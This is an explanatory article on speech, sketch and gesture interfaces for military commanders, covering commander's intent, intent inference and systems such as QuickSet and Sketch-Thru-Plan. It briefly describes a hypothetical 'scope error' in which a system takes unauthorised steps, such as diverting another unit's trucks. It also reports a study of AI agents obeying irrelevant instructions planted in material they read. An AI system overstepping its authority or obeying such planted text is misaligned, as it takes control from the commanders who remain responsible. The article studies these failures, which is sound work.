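# Human-machine interfaces for military commanders: speech, sketch, gesture and gaze input, and the risks of misread orders

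## How a machine gets from a commander's words to an action

A human-machine interface is the part of a system through which a person gives a machine instructions and gets information back. For most of the computer age this meant a keyboard, a mouse and a screen of menus. In a headquarters, the staff usually operated these. The commander spoke, drew on a map or pointed, and other officers turned the result into written orders and typed entries. Armed forces are now building interfaces that take speech, drawing, gesture or gaze directly from the commander. Software then estimates what the commander wants done, which was part of the staff officers' job.

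A multimodal interface takes two or more kinds of input and interprets them together. In 1980 Richard Bolt demonstrated one called "Put That There", in which a user moved objects on a display by pointing and speaking. *Multimodal Systems* (Baig and Kavakli, 2020) traces the development from Bolt's system to two military ones: CUBRICON, which took speech, typed text and gesture for tactical mission planning, and QuickSet, a 1997 pen-and-voice system that the US Marine Corps used as a training simulator.

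### Commander's intent

An order is a spoken, written or signalled instruction from a superior to a subordinate. It is based on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The term "commander's intent" entered US Army doctrine in 1982, in the field manual *Operations*. The military had tended to centralise its decisions during the 1970s, and events such as the failed hostage rescue in Iran suggested that commanders on the spot needed more freedom. The Army modelled the idea on *Auftragstaktik*, the German practice of giving a subordinate a goal, the resources and a time limit, and letting the subordinate choose the method.

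The U.S. Army currently defines a commander's intent, in *Mission Command* (Army Doctrine Publication 6-0, July 2019), as a brief, plain statement of why the force is carrying out the operation and what situation should exist when it ends. It should help subordinates get the results the commander wants without further orders, even when events depart from the plan. It should probably be no longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two echelons down should be able to remember it. During execution, the intent also sets the limits within which a subordinate may use initiative.

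An order's wording is distinct from its purpose and from the limits of what it authorises. Suppose a brigade commander touches a unit symbol on a digital map and says, "Move that company to the bridge before dark." The wording gives a unit, a place and a time. The purpose is to have a force across the river by morning. Most of the limits come from the intent statement, the rules of engagement and the boundaries with neighbouring units. A company commander who finds the bridge destroyed can still serve the purpose by looking for a ford, but the limits determine whether the company may enter the next battalion's sector to find one. Latitude also varies with the type of operation. The U.S. Army expects tighter control over river crossings and air assaults, where many units must act in close sequence, than over a pursuit.

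### What the order leaves unsaid

Orders are deliberately incomplete. The Army's field regulations of 1905 required an order to contain "everything which is beyond the independent authority of the subordinate, but nothing more". The subordinate supplies the rest, which two Canadian defence scientists have tried to describe.

Pigeau and McCann (2006), in *The Operational Art*, divide intent into an explicit and an implicit part. Explicit intent is the stated objective and all its elaborations. Implicit intent is what the commander leaves unsaid for speed and assumes subordinates understand. Their model starts from the infinite space of possible solutions to a military problem. Law, professional standards and ethics rule out most of it. Explicit intent marks where in the remaining region the commander thinks the right solution lies, and implicit intent includes the expectation that subordinates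 will find their own solutions within that region as the operation unfolds.

A commander who doubts that subordinates know the objective can explain it again, but one who doubts that they know the boundaries must also tell them what *not* to do. That takes far longer because unacceptable solutions greatly outnumber acceptable ones. Anyone who writes instructions for a machine has this second problem much of the time.

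People come to share explicit intent by talking, and implicit intent more slowly, by training, serving and living together. Pigeau and McCann cite interviews by Peder Beausang with 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders, who drew graphs of the effort they would spend on making their intent clear over a twelve-month operation. Most drew heavy effort for the first four to six months and a marked decline afterwards. Pigeau and McCann hypothesize that the commanders had by then grown confident that subordinates read them correctly. At best, the graphs show that confidence, and checking whether it was justified would require testing the subordinates' understanding directly.

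Bryant, Blais and Baranski, in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), present the same theory as a pyramid. Explicit intent is at the tip, followed by expectations from personal experience, then those from military doctrine and tradition, and finally those from the wider culture at the base. They caution that the layers overlap and that no evidence yet shows they have the relative influence the drawing suggests.

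A human subordinate brings all of this to an order, while a machine has only what its designers wrote into it, what its training data contained and what the current situation feed supplies. A voice system with a fixed list of commands has almost nothing below the tip of the pyramid. A large language model has learned a good deal of written doctrine and general culture, but it knows nothing about a particular brigade commander's habits unless someone supplies that information.

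### From signal to order

A commander's signal becomes an action in six stages: capture, recognition, fusion, interpretation, confirmation and execution. Real systems merge some of these stages or return to earlier ones, but the order is useful for finding where something went wrong.

Sensors capture the commander's speech and movements. A microphone records sound, a touch screen logs the position and time of each contact, a camera or an instrumented glove tracks the hand, and an eye tracker estimates where the user is looking. Even at this stage, the designer must decide what counts as input. A push-to-talk button marks the beginning and end of a spoken order, but gaze has no built-in equivalent.

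Recognition turns the raw signal into words, symbols or gestures. For speech, Baig and Kavakli list three families of method: hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of probable sound states; dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses a recording to match a stored pattern; and neural networks. Gesture recognisers have to distinguish movements with different purposes, such as pointing at an object, making a sign with a fixed meaning like "OK", or tracing a shape in the air. A good recogniser produces a hypothesis list, which ranks the possible readings and gives each a score. For the order above, the list might contain both "bridge" and "ridge". Keeping the whole list is useful because a later stage can choose the second-ranked reading over the first.

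Fusion combines the channels into one interpretation. According to Baig and Kavakli, most researchers prefer late fusion, in which each channel has its own recogniser and the system merges the results afterwards. This makes it easy to add a channel or change a vocabulary. The signals need not arrive at the same time. Baig and Kavakli reprint Sharon Oviatt's 1999 list of ten "myths" about multimodal interaction, which includes the beliefs that input is simultaneous and that combining several error-prone recognisers must produce an even less reliable result. In the evaluations Baig and Kavakli cite, multimodal interfaces made 36% fewer errors than single-input interfaces, but the task completion rate improved by only 10%. They warn against generalising from these figures, since tasks, users and environments differ, and extra inputs sometimes make performance worse.

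During interpretation, the system must match "that company" to one unit in the database and "the bridge" to one of perhaps four bridges on the map. It must also fill in what the order leaves out, such as the route, the speed, and what to do if the enemy holds the far bank. Implicit intent matters most at this stage, and a fluent system can make its worst mistakes here without any sign of trouble.

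At the confirmation step, the machine shows the commander the result. The military habit is the readback, in which the receiver repeats an order to its sender before acting on it. A readback checks that the receiver has the words right, but more is needed to check that the receiver understands the purpose. The U.S. Army manual gives a good example. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman, telling him to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant left the plan of campaign to Sherman but asked to see it. Sherman answered six days later with a plan and said in his own words that the purpose was to keep Johnston so busy that he could send no troops against the other Union armies. Grant could judge from this whether Sherman had understood him, which he could not have done if Sherman had only repeated the order.

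At execution the system transmits the order, moves a vehicle or releases a weapon. Until then, a mistake has only caused delay. Pigeau and McCann's earlier article, *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), distinguishes controlling, which is relaying an order unchanged, from commanding, which is interpreting the order and altering it to suit the situation. It holds that only humans command. By that standard, an interface that fills the gaps in an order is doing some of the commander's work. The claim about humans is partly true by definition, since the article defines command as a creative expression of *human* will. Its concern about responsibility does not depend on that definition. A military can give an automated system authority, but the system cannot accept responsibility for its actions, so the human commander still answers for them with less power over what happens.

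### Five kinds of error

People say "the machine misunderstood" about failures that have little in common. The table lists five of them, using the order to the company as the example for each.

| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition error | The system takes down the wrong word, symbol or gesture | It records "ridge" instead of "bridge" |
| Reference error | The words are right, but the system attaches them to the wrong object, place or unit | It selects B Company, whose symbol overlaps the one the commander touched |
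| State error | The operator gives an input that would be right if the device were in the state the operator believes it to be in, and it is not | The commander drags the symbol to try out a move, thinking the console is in planning mode; it is live and sends the order |
| Intent error | The system carries out the order as worded, but this does not serve the purpose behind it | The company reaches the bridge before dark, although the bridge is down and nobody can cross |
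| Scope error | The system does something the order did not authorise | To meet the deadline, it also diverts a neighbouring battalion's trucks |

Each kind of error needs a different safeguard. A spoken readback exposes the misheard word "ridge". It doesn't reveal that the system has chosen B Company by mistake, because the words "that company" are read back correctly, so the system must highlight the chosen unit on the map. A state error can occur even when the recogniser works perfectly, and the safeguard is a display that makes the current mode unmistakable. Checking the wording can't catch an intent error, because the wording was right. A scope error can occur even when the system correctly interprets both the order and its purpose, if it finds an effective way to reach the goal and nothing stops it from taking a step it wasn't authorised to take.

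### Estimating intent, and when to ask

Intent inference means estimating what a person wants done from what they say, draw, point at or look at, and from the situation. Its usual mathematical form is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(intent | signals) ∝ P(signals | intent) × P(intent | context)

The left side is the probability of an intent given the signals. It is proportional to the probability of receiving those signals if that were the intent, times the prior probability of that intent, which is how likely it was in this context before the commander gave any signal.

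In this example, the commander must have meant either the bridge or the ridge. The brigade is preparing a river crossing, so the prior probability is 0.9 for the bridge and 0.1 for the ridge. The recording is noisy and sounds somewhat more like "ridge". The probability of such a sound is 0.4 if the commander meant the bridge and 0.6 if the commander meant the ridge. Multiplying each prior by the matching sound probability gives 0.36 for the bridge and 0.06 for the ridge. Dividing 0.36 by the sum of the two gives the bridge a probability of 0.86, so context outweighs the sound.

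Now the commander also taps the destination, and the tap lands nearer the ridge. Suppose the probability of a tap there is 0.2 if the commander means the bridge and 0.7 if the commander means the ridge. The products become 0.072 and 0.042, and the probability of the bridge falls to 0.63. Multiplying the probabilities from speech and touch assumes that, for a given intent, errors in the two channels are independent. The assumption fails when a jolt of the vehicle disturbs the commander's voice and finger at the same moment.

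A prior taken from the plan helps the machine correct for noise when the commander wants what everyone expects. If the commander has just seen something that changes the plan and does mean the ridge, the prior makes the machine less likely to interpret the order correctly. Commander's intent exists for situations where the plan no longer fits, which is also when this prior is least reliable.

A probability alone does not settle whether to act. Let p be the probability that the leading interpretation is right, L the loss from a wrong action and C the cost of asking, in time and attention. If asking always settles the matter, the system should ask when

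(1 − p) × L > C

With p = 0.95 and a loss from a wrong action 10 times the loss from asking, the expected loss from acting is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 times the loss from asking, so the system should act. If a wrong action would lose 1,000 times as much as asking, the expected loss from acting is 50 times the loss from asking, so the system should ask. The same confidence is therefore high enough for moving a map window but far too low for a strike. Acting without a question requires 90% confidence in the low-stakes case and 99.9% in the high-stakes case, and the bridge, at 0.63, meets neither threshold.

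The rule takes p as given, but p may be badly wrong. At the higher stakes, a system that reports p as 0.9995 would act, because the expected loss from acting is half the loss from asking a question. If interpretations with that score are actually right 99 times in 100, the expected loss from acting is ten times the loss from asking, and the system should ask. An overestimate of less than one percentage point is therefore enough to produce the wrong decision. Measuring a recogniser's accuracy that finely takes a very large number of test cases, preferably collected in the noise and stress in which people will use it.

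Repeated questions also wear the commander down. After confirming forty correct orders in a row, a commander will probably check the forty-first less carefully and may confirm a wrong one. If the commander catches a wrong interpretation with probability q, asking is worthwhile when q × (1 − p) × L > C. Suppose the system's interpretation is 95% likely to be right (p = 0.95), the loss from acting on a wrong one is 1,000 times the loss from asking (L = 1,000C), and the commander catches half the errors (q = 0.5). The system should still ask, but the expected loss from errors the commander misses is 25C.

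## How often company commanders matched their commander's intent

Human subordinates misread intent too, so a machine's failure rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, measured the human rate in four active US Army battalions, which are units of several hundred soldiers divided into companies. When the plan no longer fit events, company commanders matched their battalion commander's intent in 11 of 32 cases.

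### The experiment

Two of the units were armour battalions, one was mechanised infantry and one was a ground cavalry squadron. The researchers gave each battalion commander a brigade order with maps from a real training scenario. The order told the battalion to defend its sector and be ready to counterattack. The battalion staff had a week to write their own order, including an intent statement. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write company orders and brief them to the battalion commander, so each battalion commander had heard every subordinate's plan before the test began.

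An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, something blocked the company from its assigned mission, but it could still achieve the battalion commander's overall intent. In the second, the company had finished its mission more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The researchers made sure that the intent statement held enough information to respond to both. Suppose a battalion commander wants a company on a hill to keep the enemy off a road. If the company can't reach the hill, its commander can still block the road somewhere else. If it takes the hill early, its commander can use the same purpose to judge whether to stay.

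Each battalion commander first said what he expected his company commanders to do. The company commanders were then videotaped thinking aloud as they worked through the reports. After watching the tapes, the battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in 17 of the 32 episodes, or 53%.

The researchers discounted six of the 17 matches. In three, the company commander stayed in place, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because he had misinterpreted the information. In the other three, the company commander's decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's, but the battalion commander had accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34%.

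The three lucky matches could be identified only because the officers had reasoned aloud. If an AI system were scored only on its final decisions, matches like these would count as successes.

### Why they missed

The errors in this experiment were mostly intent errors, and nobody misheard a word. The company commanders who succeeded began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion's procedures and the intent statement, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before moving. Those who failed generally did not refer to the intent statement.

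Company commanders also failed in other ways. One decided to reposition his company too late, so the enemy would have hit its flank while it was moving. A few put off acting until they had more information. Some received reports on enemy units but didn't include them in their assessment of the battle. Others stuck to their assigned mission after a major event on an adjacent part of the battlefield had put the battalion's larger goal at risk. Sometimes the battalion and company commanders meant different things by a doctrinal term such as "delay", which a readback would not reveal.

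Shattuck and Woods connect these failures with earlier work on nuclear power plants, where some operators kept following a procedure after circumstances had changed and others departed from it without the knowledge to do so safely. Telling subordinates to show more initiative would reduce the first kind of mistake and probably increase the second.

The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did no better at matching their commander's intent. This is only weak evidence against the theory that people come to share implicit intent by serving together. With only 16 company commanders, a correlation between time served and success would have to reach about 0.5 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

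### How far to trust the 34%

The sample is small. With 11 matches in 32 episodes, a simple 95% confidence interval is about 20% to 52%, assuming the episodes are independent. But each officer answered twice, and four officers worked from the same battalion order. If outcomes within a battalion had a correlation of just 0.1, the interval would widen to roughly 17% to 57%.

The experiment also had no comparison group of officers who received the situation reports and the battalion order without its intent statement, so it can't show how much the statement helped. No second battalion commander was asked to answer from the same order, either. If two experienced commanders would often disagree about what to do, then 34% is less alarming than it looks. Former battalion commanders watched the tapes as neutral observers, but the chapter includes no scores from them.

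Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, raises a more basic objection in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (2009). The battalion commanders who judged the matches had written the intent themselves and had already committed to a particular course of action. Stewart argues that they were judging whether a subordinate had chosen the same course of action, whereas an intent statement can instead set bounds within which any solution is acceptable. On that view, the three responses "along the right lines" may have been good solutions, and so may some of the 15 outright misses, but the researchers did not check.

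Stewart is right about what the experiment scored, and the 34% is best read as the minimum share of decisions that stayed within intent. But some of the misses were failures under either standard, because an officer who exposes his flank, or who holds to his mission while the larger plan collapses, has not found a creative alternative.

Conditions were also easy. The officers had a week to study the order, in garrison rather than in combat. The battalion commanders knew that the research was about intent, so they had good reason to write their statements carefully.

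### What the statements contained

The intent statements themselves may be part of the problem. Gary Klein, who studies decision-making, collected 97 of them. They ranged from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. Few subordinates could remember the longest ones.

Klein and his colleagues also sorted the contents of 35 intent statements from brigade and battalion exercises into seven categories. Stewart reports that only eight mentioned the higher-level goals that the mission served, while more than a third of the text described the plan, which already appeared elsewhere in the order. Klein suspected that the exercise was partly to blame, since no division or corps took part. Stewart suspects an American habit of directing subordinates closely. British and Australian officers ranked the purpose of the mission much higher in surveys than it ranked in the American statements, but the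 surveys covered what officers thought a statement should contain, while Klein studied what commanders wrote.

Outcomes to avoid, which Klein called anti-goals, appeared least often. The Australian officers also rated them least important, and the British officers, who drew up their own categories, included no equivalent. Anyone who gives such a statement to a machine would have to add the outcomes to avoid.

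Dotterer reports in *Commander's Intent* a similar complaint from observers at a US Army training centre, who saw company commanders label as intent guidance so long that it overlapped with the plan. One brigade commander whom Shattuck studied was proud of his written intent statements, but one long example consisted mostly of instructions to each unit. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the unit's mission, he replied with some irritation that if it failed, another task force would not get through. The battalion commander learned more from this reply than from the written statement.

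Shattuck and Woods explain the problem as a choice between describing a path and an end state. A statement that lists steps gives the subordinate one path to the goal, and if something unforeseen blocks it, the remaining steps are useless. A statement that describes the end state and the limits lets the subordinate find another way. Doctrine varies on this, and the Australian definition quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), an article on applying mission command to military robots, still includes method alongside purpose and end state.

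### Measuring agreement by degrees

There appears to be no published repetition of the experiment with other battalions. Later researchers have mostly changed the measure.

Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, had leader and subordinate rank the same list of possible actions in a simulated law-enforcement task. They then calculated a rank-order correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The common version, Spearman's, is

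ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of actions and d is the difference between the two ranks given to each one. A subordinate who thinks along the right lines gets partial credit, which a yes-or-no judgment can't give.

This measure also has a weakness, because a subordinate's ranking can correlate highly with the commander's even when he misses the intent by the standard of the battalion experiment. If he ranks five actions as the commander does but swaps the first two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, yet he will carry out the wrong action.

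When missions changed unexpectedly, stating the values for setting priorities produced more agreement than stating the commander's preferred actions. This supports the case against describing a path, although the task was quite different from a battalion defence.

Values can also go down the chain as numbers. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Commander's Intent in a Chain of Command With Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, asked two air force commanders to give weights to three criteria in air defence operations: survival of their own aircraft, destruction of enemy aircraft and expenditure of missiles. Finnish Air Force staff officers then planned the operations with and without the weights. The method scores a plan by

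V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

where each v is the plan's score on one criterion and each w is the weight the commander gave it. Take two invented plans with equal scores of 0.6 for saving missiles. Plan A scores 0.9 for survival and 0.4 for kills, and plan B scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.6 for survival, 0.3 for kills and 0.1 for missiles, plan A wins by 0.72 to 0.63. If the commander swaps the first two weights, plan B wins by 0.75 to 0.57. A written statement that "both survival and attrition matter" would leave the staff to guess which.

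In simulation, the plans made with the weights matched the commanders' original intent more closely, but this is limited evidence from only two commanders and two operations. Somebody also has to choose the criteria beforehand, so a consideration that nobody foresaw has no weight. The weights still have a clear advantage for machines, which can use them directly.

Training seems to help, at least briefly. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) tested a folding pocket card with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. The card guides a leader through a scenario and a series of "what if" questions, and prompts him to discuss why each answer does or doesn't fit his intent. After 45 to 75 minutes of this, subordinates' answers matched their leader's significantly better than before, and 70% of participants said they had learned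 something about the leader's intent. But the study had no control group, and the researchers assembled many of the teams at random that day, so any hour-long conversation might have brought the strangers' answers closer together. The match would also improve if leaders moved towards their subordinates' answers.

### Machines in the subordinate's place

No published study seems to have run the battalion experiment on an AI system. The nearest test is a civilian one, *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. The opening instruction covers at most two of the requirements, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none. The agent can discover the rest from the project's files and records or by running experiments. In one example, a user asks for a module that retries failed payments. The logs show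 that the payment provider has usually charged the customer already and only the reply went missing, so an agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge people twice.

The success rates of eight leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they received the partial instruction instead of the full one. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell by 53 points. A gap remained even when models could submit up to four times, with feedback from a simulated user after each failure. Models told to treat the instruction as evidence met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements than models told to follow it literally. In most of the failures, the agent could have done the work but used the evidence poorly. Some agents never opened the record they needed, and others printed the evidence and then ignored it, much as some company commanders ignored reports they had received on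 the enemy.

The two sets of figures are not comparable. Success here means meeting all five requirements, and an agent with an independent 80% chance of meeting each one would meet all five only 33% of the time. The company commanders also had a written statement of purpose with enough information for the decision, whereas the simulated users lacked some of the information they needed.

Agents can also err by following instructions they should ignore. *No More, No Less* (2026) placed instructions in material that agents encountered while working at a computer terminal, some needed for the task and some irrelevant. In a substantial share of runs, the agent obeyed both. Ability at the task was only loosely related to following the right instructions. GPT-5.5 was the most capable model tested but comparatively poor at ignoring the irrelevant instructions, while Claude Opus 4.7 was about as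 good at ignoring them as it was at the task.

Other work covers parts of the problem. *ALIGN* (2025) presents software that makes a language model decide according to a chosen person's attributes, such as a strong concern for fairness in medical triage. This is a crude form of implicit intent, and it doesn't involve an order that events have overtaken. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that four commercial models passed the college's oral examination in early 2026, but the examination tests strategic thinking and doesn't require candidates to infer a particular commander's wishes. In *Stop Using AI*, Nichols (2026), an Air Force major, argues for putting AI agents under commander's intent as subordinates. He draws on his own hobby project and offers no measurements, but he proposes year-long pilot units that would keep records of every mission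 order, agent tasking and human intervention, which would be useful data.

The battalion experiment would be easy to adapt for testing a model. The model could receive the battalion order and the two situation reports, and officers who did not write the order could judge whether its decision stayed within the intent. Half the runs should omit the intent statement. Estimating a success rate near 34% to within five percentage points would take about 350 independent episodes. A model can produce 350 answers to the same order in an afternoon, but they would reveal little about how it handles other orders, so most of the work would be writing different orders and finding officers to judge the results.

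## Sketch-Thru-Plan: speaking and drawing on a map

Military staffs traditionally made plans by talking while they drew with grease pencils on a plastic sheet over a paper map. This method required no interface training and could not crash, but someone had to copy the result into a computer. Sketch-Thru-Plan (STP) removes the copying step. A planner draws a point, line or area on a digital map and says what it is, and the system places the matching military symbol there and saves it in its database.

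Adapx developed STP between 2009 and 2011 for Deep Green, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Deep Green was meant to simulate a course of action (COA), a plan for which units do what, where and when, against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous responses. Planners needed a fast way to enter their COAs. Adapx's chief executive, Ken Schneider, described the company's aim in Army Technology as helping to "reduce data entry obstacles". STP should be judged by that aim, which is more modest than inferring a commander's intent. Of the six stages between signal and action, STP automates capture, recognition and fusion, and leaves most of the interpretation to the planner.

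### From "Put That There" to QuickSet

Speech was the main input in Bolt's 1980 system, and when the user said "that", the software checked where the user was pointing. *Unification-based Multimodal Integration* (Johnston, Cohen and colleagues, 1997) reviewed later systems and found that most still worked this way. They used gesture for little more than pointing, and consulted it only when they had to match a phrase such as "this one" to an object. No system had a general method for combining speech and gesture that other developers could reuse.

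QuickSet ran on a three-pound handheld PC and set up simulated battles for training Marine Corps platoon leaders. Users could draw lines, areas and symbols as well as point, and either speech or pen could lead. Drawing helped most with anything that had a shape or a position. With an earlier speech-only interface to the same simulator, adding a named line to the map took a spoken sentence of 24 words, including two six-digit grid positions. A QuickSet user drew the line and said "phase line green".

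An experiment by Sharon Oviatt had suggested that this would help. The same people did map tasks with speech only, with a pen only and with both. The results match the 36% and 10% gains that Baig and Kavakli cite for multimodal interfaces in general, but Oviatt's gains were over speech alone, on map tasks. Location errors made up 48% of the users' errors, and the pen nearly eliminated them, so the experiment mainly shows that people are bad at describing places in words. It does not show how speech and pen compare with a mouse and menus.

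In *QuickSet*, Cohen, Johnston and colleagues describe the system's first hard field test, an exercise at Fort Bragg in which the US Army's 82nd Airborne used it in a tent amid explosions, low-flying jets and generators. Speaking to it was not feasible, so the users drew instead. The developers made sure users could do every task with the pen alone or with speech alone.

### How unification combines the channels

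QuickSet combined speech and drawing by unification, which merges two partial descriptions into one if they are consistent. Each description is a list of features, some with values and some blank. If both descriptions give a value for the same feature, the values must agree, and if only one does, the merged description uses that value. A feature can also have a type, which limits the values it can take.

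Suppose the user makes a short mark on the map and says "M1A1 platoon", meaning a platoon of M1A1 tanks. The phrase specifies a unit to create, but not where to put it. The mark gives a location, but it is sloppy, and the gesture recogniser can't tell whether it is a point or a short line, so it passes on both readings.

| Feature | Speech | Mark read as a point | Mark read as a line |
|---|---|---|---|
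| Command | Create a unit | Any | Any |
| Object | M1A1 platoon | Blank | Blank |
| Location | Blank, but must be a point | Point at 95305, 94365 | Line through three positions |
| Merges with the speech? | | Yes | No |

A unit's location must be a point, so the system merges the speech only with the reading of the mark as a point, and creates the platoon there. If the user had said "barbed wire", which needs a line, the system would have used the reading of the mark as a line instead.

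Timing determines which inputs the system tries to merge. People using a pen and speech together usually speak while they draw or shortly afterwards, and very rarely before. QuickSet therefore pairs a phrase with a drawing if the two overlap in time, or if the phrase begins within about three to four seconds after the drawing ends. It then tries every reading of the phrase with every reading of the drawing. Each pair gets a score:

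score = P(speech reading) × P(drawing reading) if the two unify, and 0 if they don't

The system chooses the pair of readings with the highest score. That pair need not include the top reading from either recogniser, so each channel can correct the other's mistakes. The researchers call this mutual disambiguation.

In an invented example, a user draws three small marks on a river and says "boats". The speech recogniser ranks the wrong word first, scoring "boat" at 0.55 and "boats" at 0.45. The gesture recogniser scores one object at 0.1 and three objects at 0.9.

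| Speech reading | Drawing reading | Product | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "boat" (0.55) | One object (0.1) | 0.055 | Yes |
| "boat" (0.55) | Three objects (0.9) | 0.495 | No |
| "boats" (0.45) | One object (0.1) | 0.045 | No |
| "boats" (0.45) | Three objects (0.9) | 0.405 | Yes |

The agreement rule leaves only the first and last pairs. Their products add up to 0.46, so "boats" with three objects has a probability of 0.405 / 0.46, or about 0.88. The speech recogniser alone would have chosen "boat". Multiplication without the agreement rule would also have failed, because the largest product in the table is for "boat" with three objects, a contradictory pair.

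The same arithmetic can let an error in the sketch cause an error in the speech recognition. If the user meant one boat and a faulty screen recorded three marks, the numbers would be the same and the system would reject a word it had recognized correctly. Unification also doesn't help when the wrong reading fits the drawing as well as the right one. "Mechanized platoon" and "mechanized company" both need a point, so a mark on the map can't be used to tell which one the user said.

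In 1997, QuickSet could do only part of this. Cohen and colleagues explain that its speech recogniser gave only its single best reading, so a drawing could rule out a misheard phrase but couldn't replace it with the second-ranked one. Ruling phrases out was still useful with an open microphone. If the recogniser picked up "M1A1 platoon" from background talk and nobody had drawn anything, QuickSet ignored it. The evidence at that stage was also informal, as Johnston and colleagues had only observed that speech resolved ambiguous drawings.

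In later measurements on QuickSet, mutual disambiguation cut the error rate by 15% to 67%. These are relative cuts, so if 20 inputs in 100 went wrong without it, 17 would still go wrong after a 15% cut and about 7 after a 67% cut. The developers considered it most valuable in loud places, for speakers with heavy accents, and for people who draw on the move or with a tired arm.

Some drawings, such as the symbol for a fortified line, are complete commands on their own, but QuickSet still waited a few seconds for speech before acting on them. If the user said "barbed wire" in that time, the system treated the drawing as a plain line and created barbed wire. It used the combined reading of speech and drawing even when the drawing alone scored higher. Johnston and colleagues chose this rule because a drawing can look like a complete command by accident, and they planned to replace it with a weighting.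 The rule delayed every pen-only command and created some risk that a stray remark would change a symbol.

### Inside Sketch-Thru-Plan

QuickSet recognised about 250 unit symbols and 180 tactical graphics, which are lines and areas that mark things such as routes and boundaries. STP recognises more than 4,000 configurations. There are so many because military symbols are built from parts. A unit symbol has a frame whose shape and colour show which side the unit is on, a mark on top for its size, a sign in the middle for its role and a label at the side. Menu-driven systems need long lists to cover the combinations, which leave less room for the map. An officer who has learned the symbols can say "hostile mechanized infantry platoon" without looking anything up.

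STP uses a Microsoft speech recogniser with a grammar, a set of rules that defines every phrase the system will accept. One parser handles noun phrases and allows their parts in any order, so a planner may say "strength reduced" before or after "platoon". A second parser, Gemini (unrelated to Google's models), handles sentences with verbs, such as "Resupply along MSR alpha", where MSR means main supply route. The rules for these sentences come from a table that lists what each military task requires.

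Context narrows the grammar further. If the planner draws a stroke over a symbol already on the map, STP treats this as a likely change to that symbol and switches to a grammar of attributes and values. With fewer possible phrases, the recogniser is less likely to choose the wrong one. But the stroke may be ambiguous, so STP runs several recognisers at once, each with a different grammar, and compares their results. The microphone is always on, but STP links recognition to touches on the screen, so officers can talk to each other without creating units.

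The designers also ask planners to speak in short phrases, because people hesitate and correct themselves in long sentences, which makes their speech hard to parse. To set up a restricted zone for aircraft, a planner draws the area and says its type and times, then marks it again and adds the altitudes. The designers considered open dictation, in which a recogniser accepts any sentence, but a model for that would need a large collection of recorded military speech, which is probably classified.

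Drawing recognition begins by deciding which strokes belong together. STP adds a new stroke to the current symbol if it starts close enough to the last one in both space and time. The allowed gap grows with the size of the symbol. For a unit symbol, STP looks for the frame first and then examines the places where the other parts should be. It compares each part with a library of templates, using a variant of the Hausdorff distance. In its basic form, the distance from a set of points A to a set B is

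h(A, B) = max over a in A of [ min over b in B of d(a, b) ]

where d is the ordinary distance between two points. For every point in the drawing, the calculation finds the nearest point in the template and then keeps the worst of these distances. A small result means that no part of the drawing is far from the template. The basic form has an obvious weakness for hand drawing, since a single stray tail of ink can ruin a good match. STP's variant works with the distances and angles between strokes.

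Fixed-shape templates don't work for tactical graphics, because a front line or a boundary has to follow the ground. STP breaks each drawing into line segments and the points where they join, and matches the resulting graph against pieces that can stretch or bend. Rules then combine the matched pieces into symbols, so a row of semicircles, for example, becomes the forward line of a force's own troops.

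The last component comes closest to inferring intent. STP has a list of more than 150 tactical tasks, each requiring certain kinds of symbols. As the planner adds symbols, STP searches for sets that fit a task and are close enough in space and time. If the map has a supply unit and Main Supply Route A, STP proposes the task "Resupply along Main Supply Route A". The planner ticks a box to accept it, and STP adds the task to the schedule. It can later produce a draft operations order from the accepted tasks and the graphics.

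### How accurately it recognises symbols

Most of the published evidence on STP comes from its developers. The US military took part in the evaluations, and outside evaluators produced two of the accuracy figures.

| Test | Data | Correct | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing alone, 2008 | 172 symbols | 73%; next-best recogniser 57% | Third party chosen by DARPA |
| Speech with drawing, 2008 | Number of trials not published | 96% | External contractor |
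| Speech with drawing, moving vehicles | 2 speakers, 221 commands | 94.5% | No outside evaluator named |
| Speech with drawing, recorded vehicle noise in a laboratory | Same 2 speakers, 220 commands | 93.3% | No outside evaluator named |

Comparing 73% with 57% is fair because both recognisers were built for the same symbols and processed the same drawings. Both scores count only the first entry on the hypothesis list, so the right symbol may often have been second or third.

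The rise from 73% to 96% is harder to attribute to mutual disambiguation, because the two tests asked for different things. In the first, the planner had to draw the whole symbol, and the software had to identify it from the drawing alone. Most people who use both speech and drawing just mark a point or a line and say the symbol's name, so the software gets the identity from speech and only the location from the drawing. A test of speech alone on the same names would show how much the drawing contributes, but the developers published none. The 73% still matters in practice, because it is roughly what a planner can expect when noise makes speech impossible, as it did at Fort Bragg.

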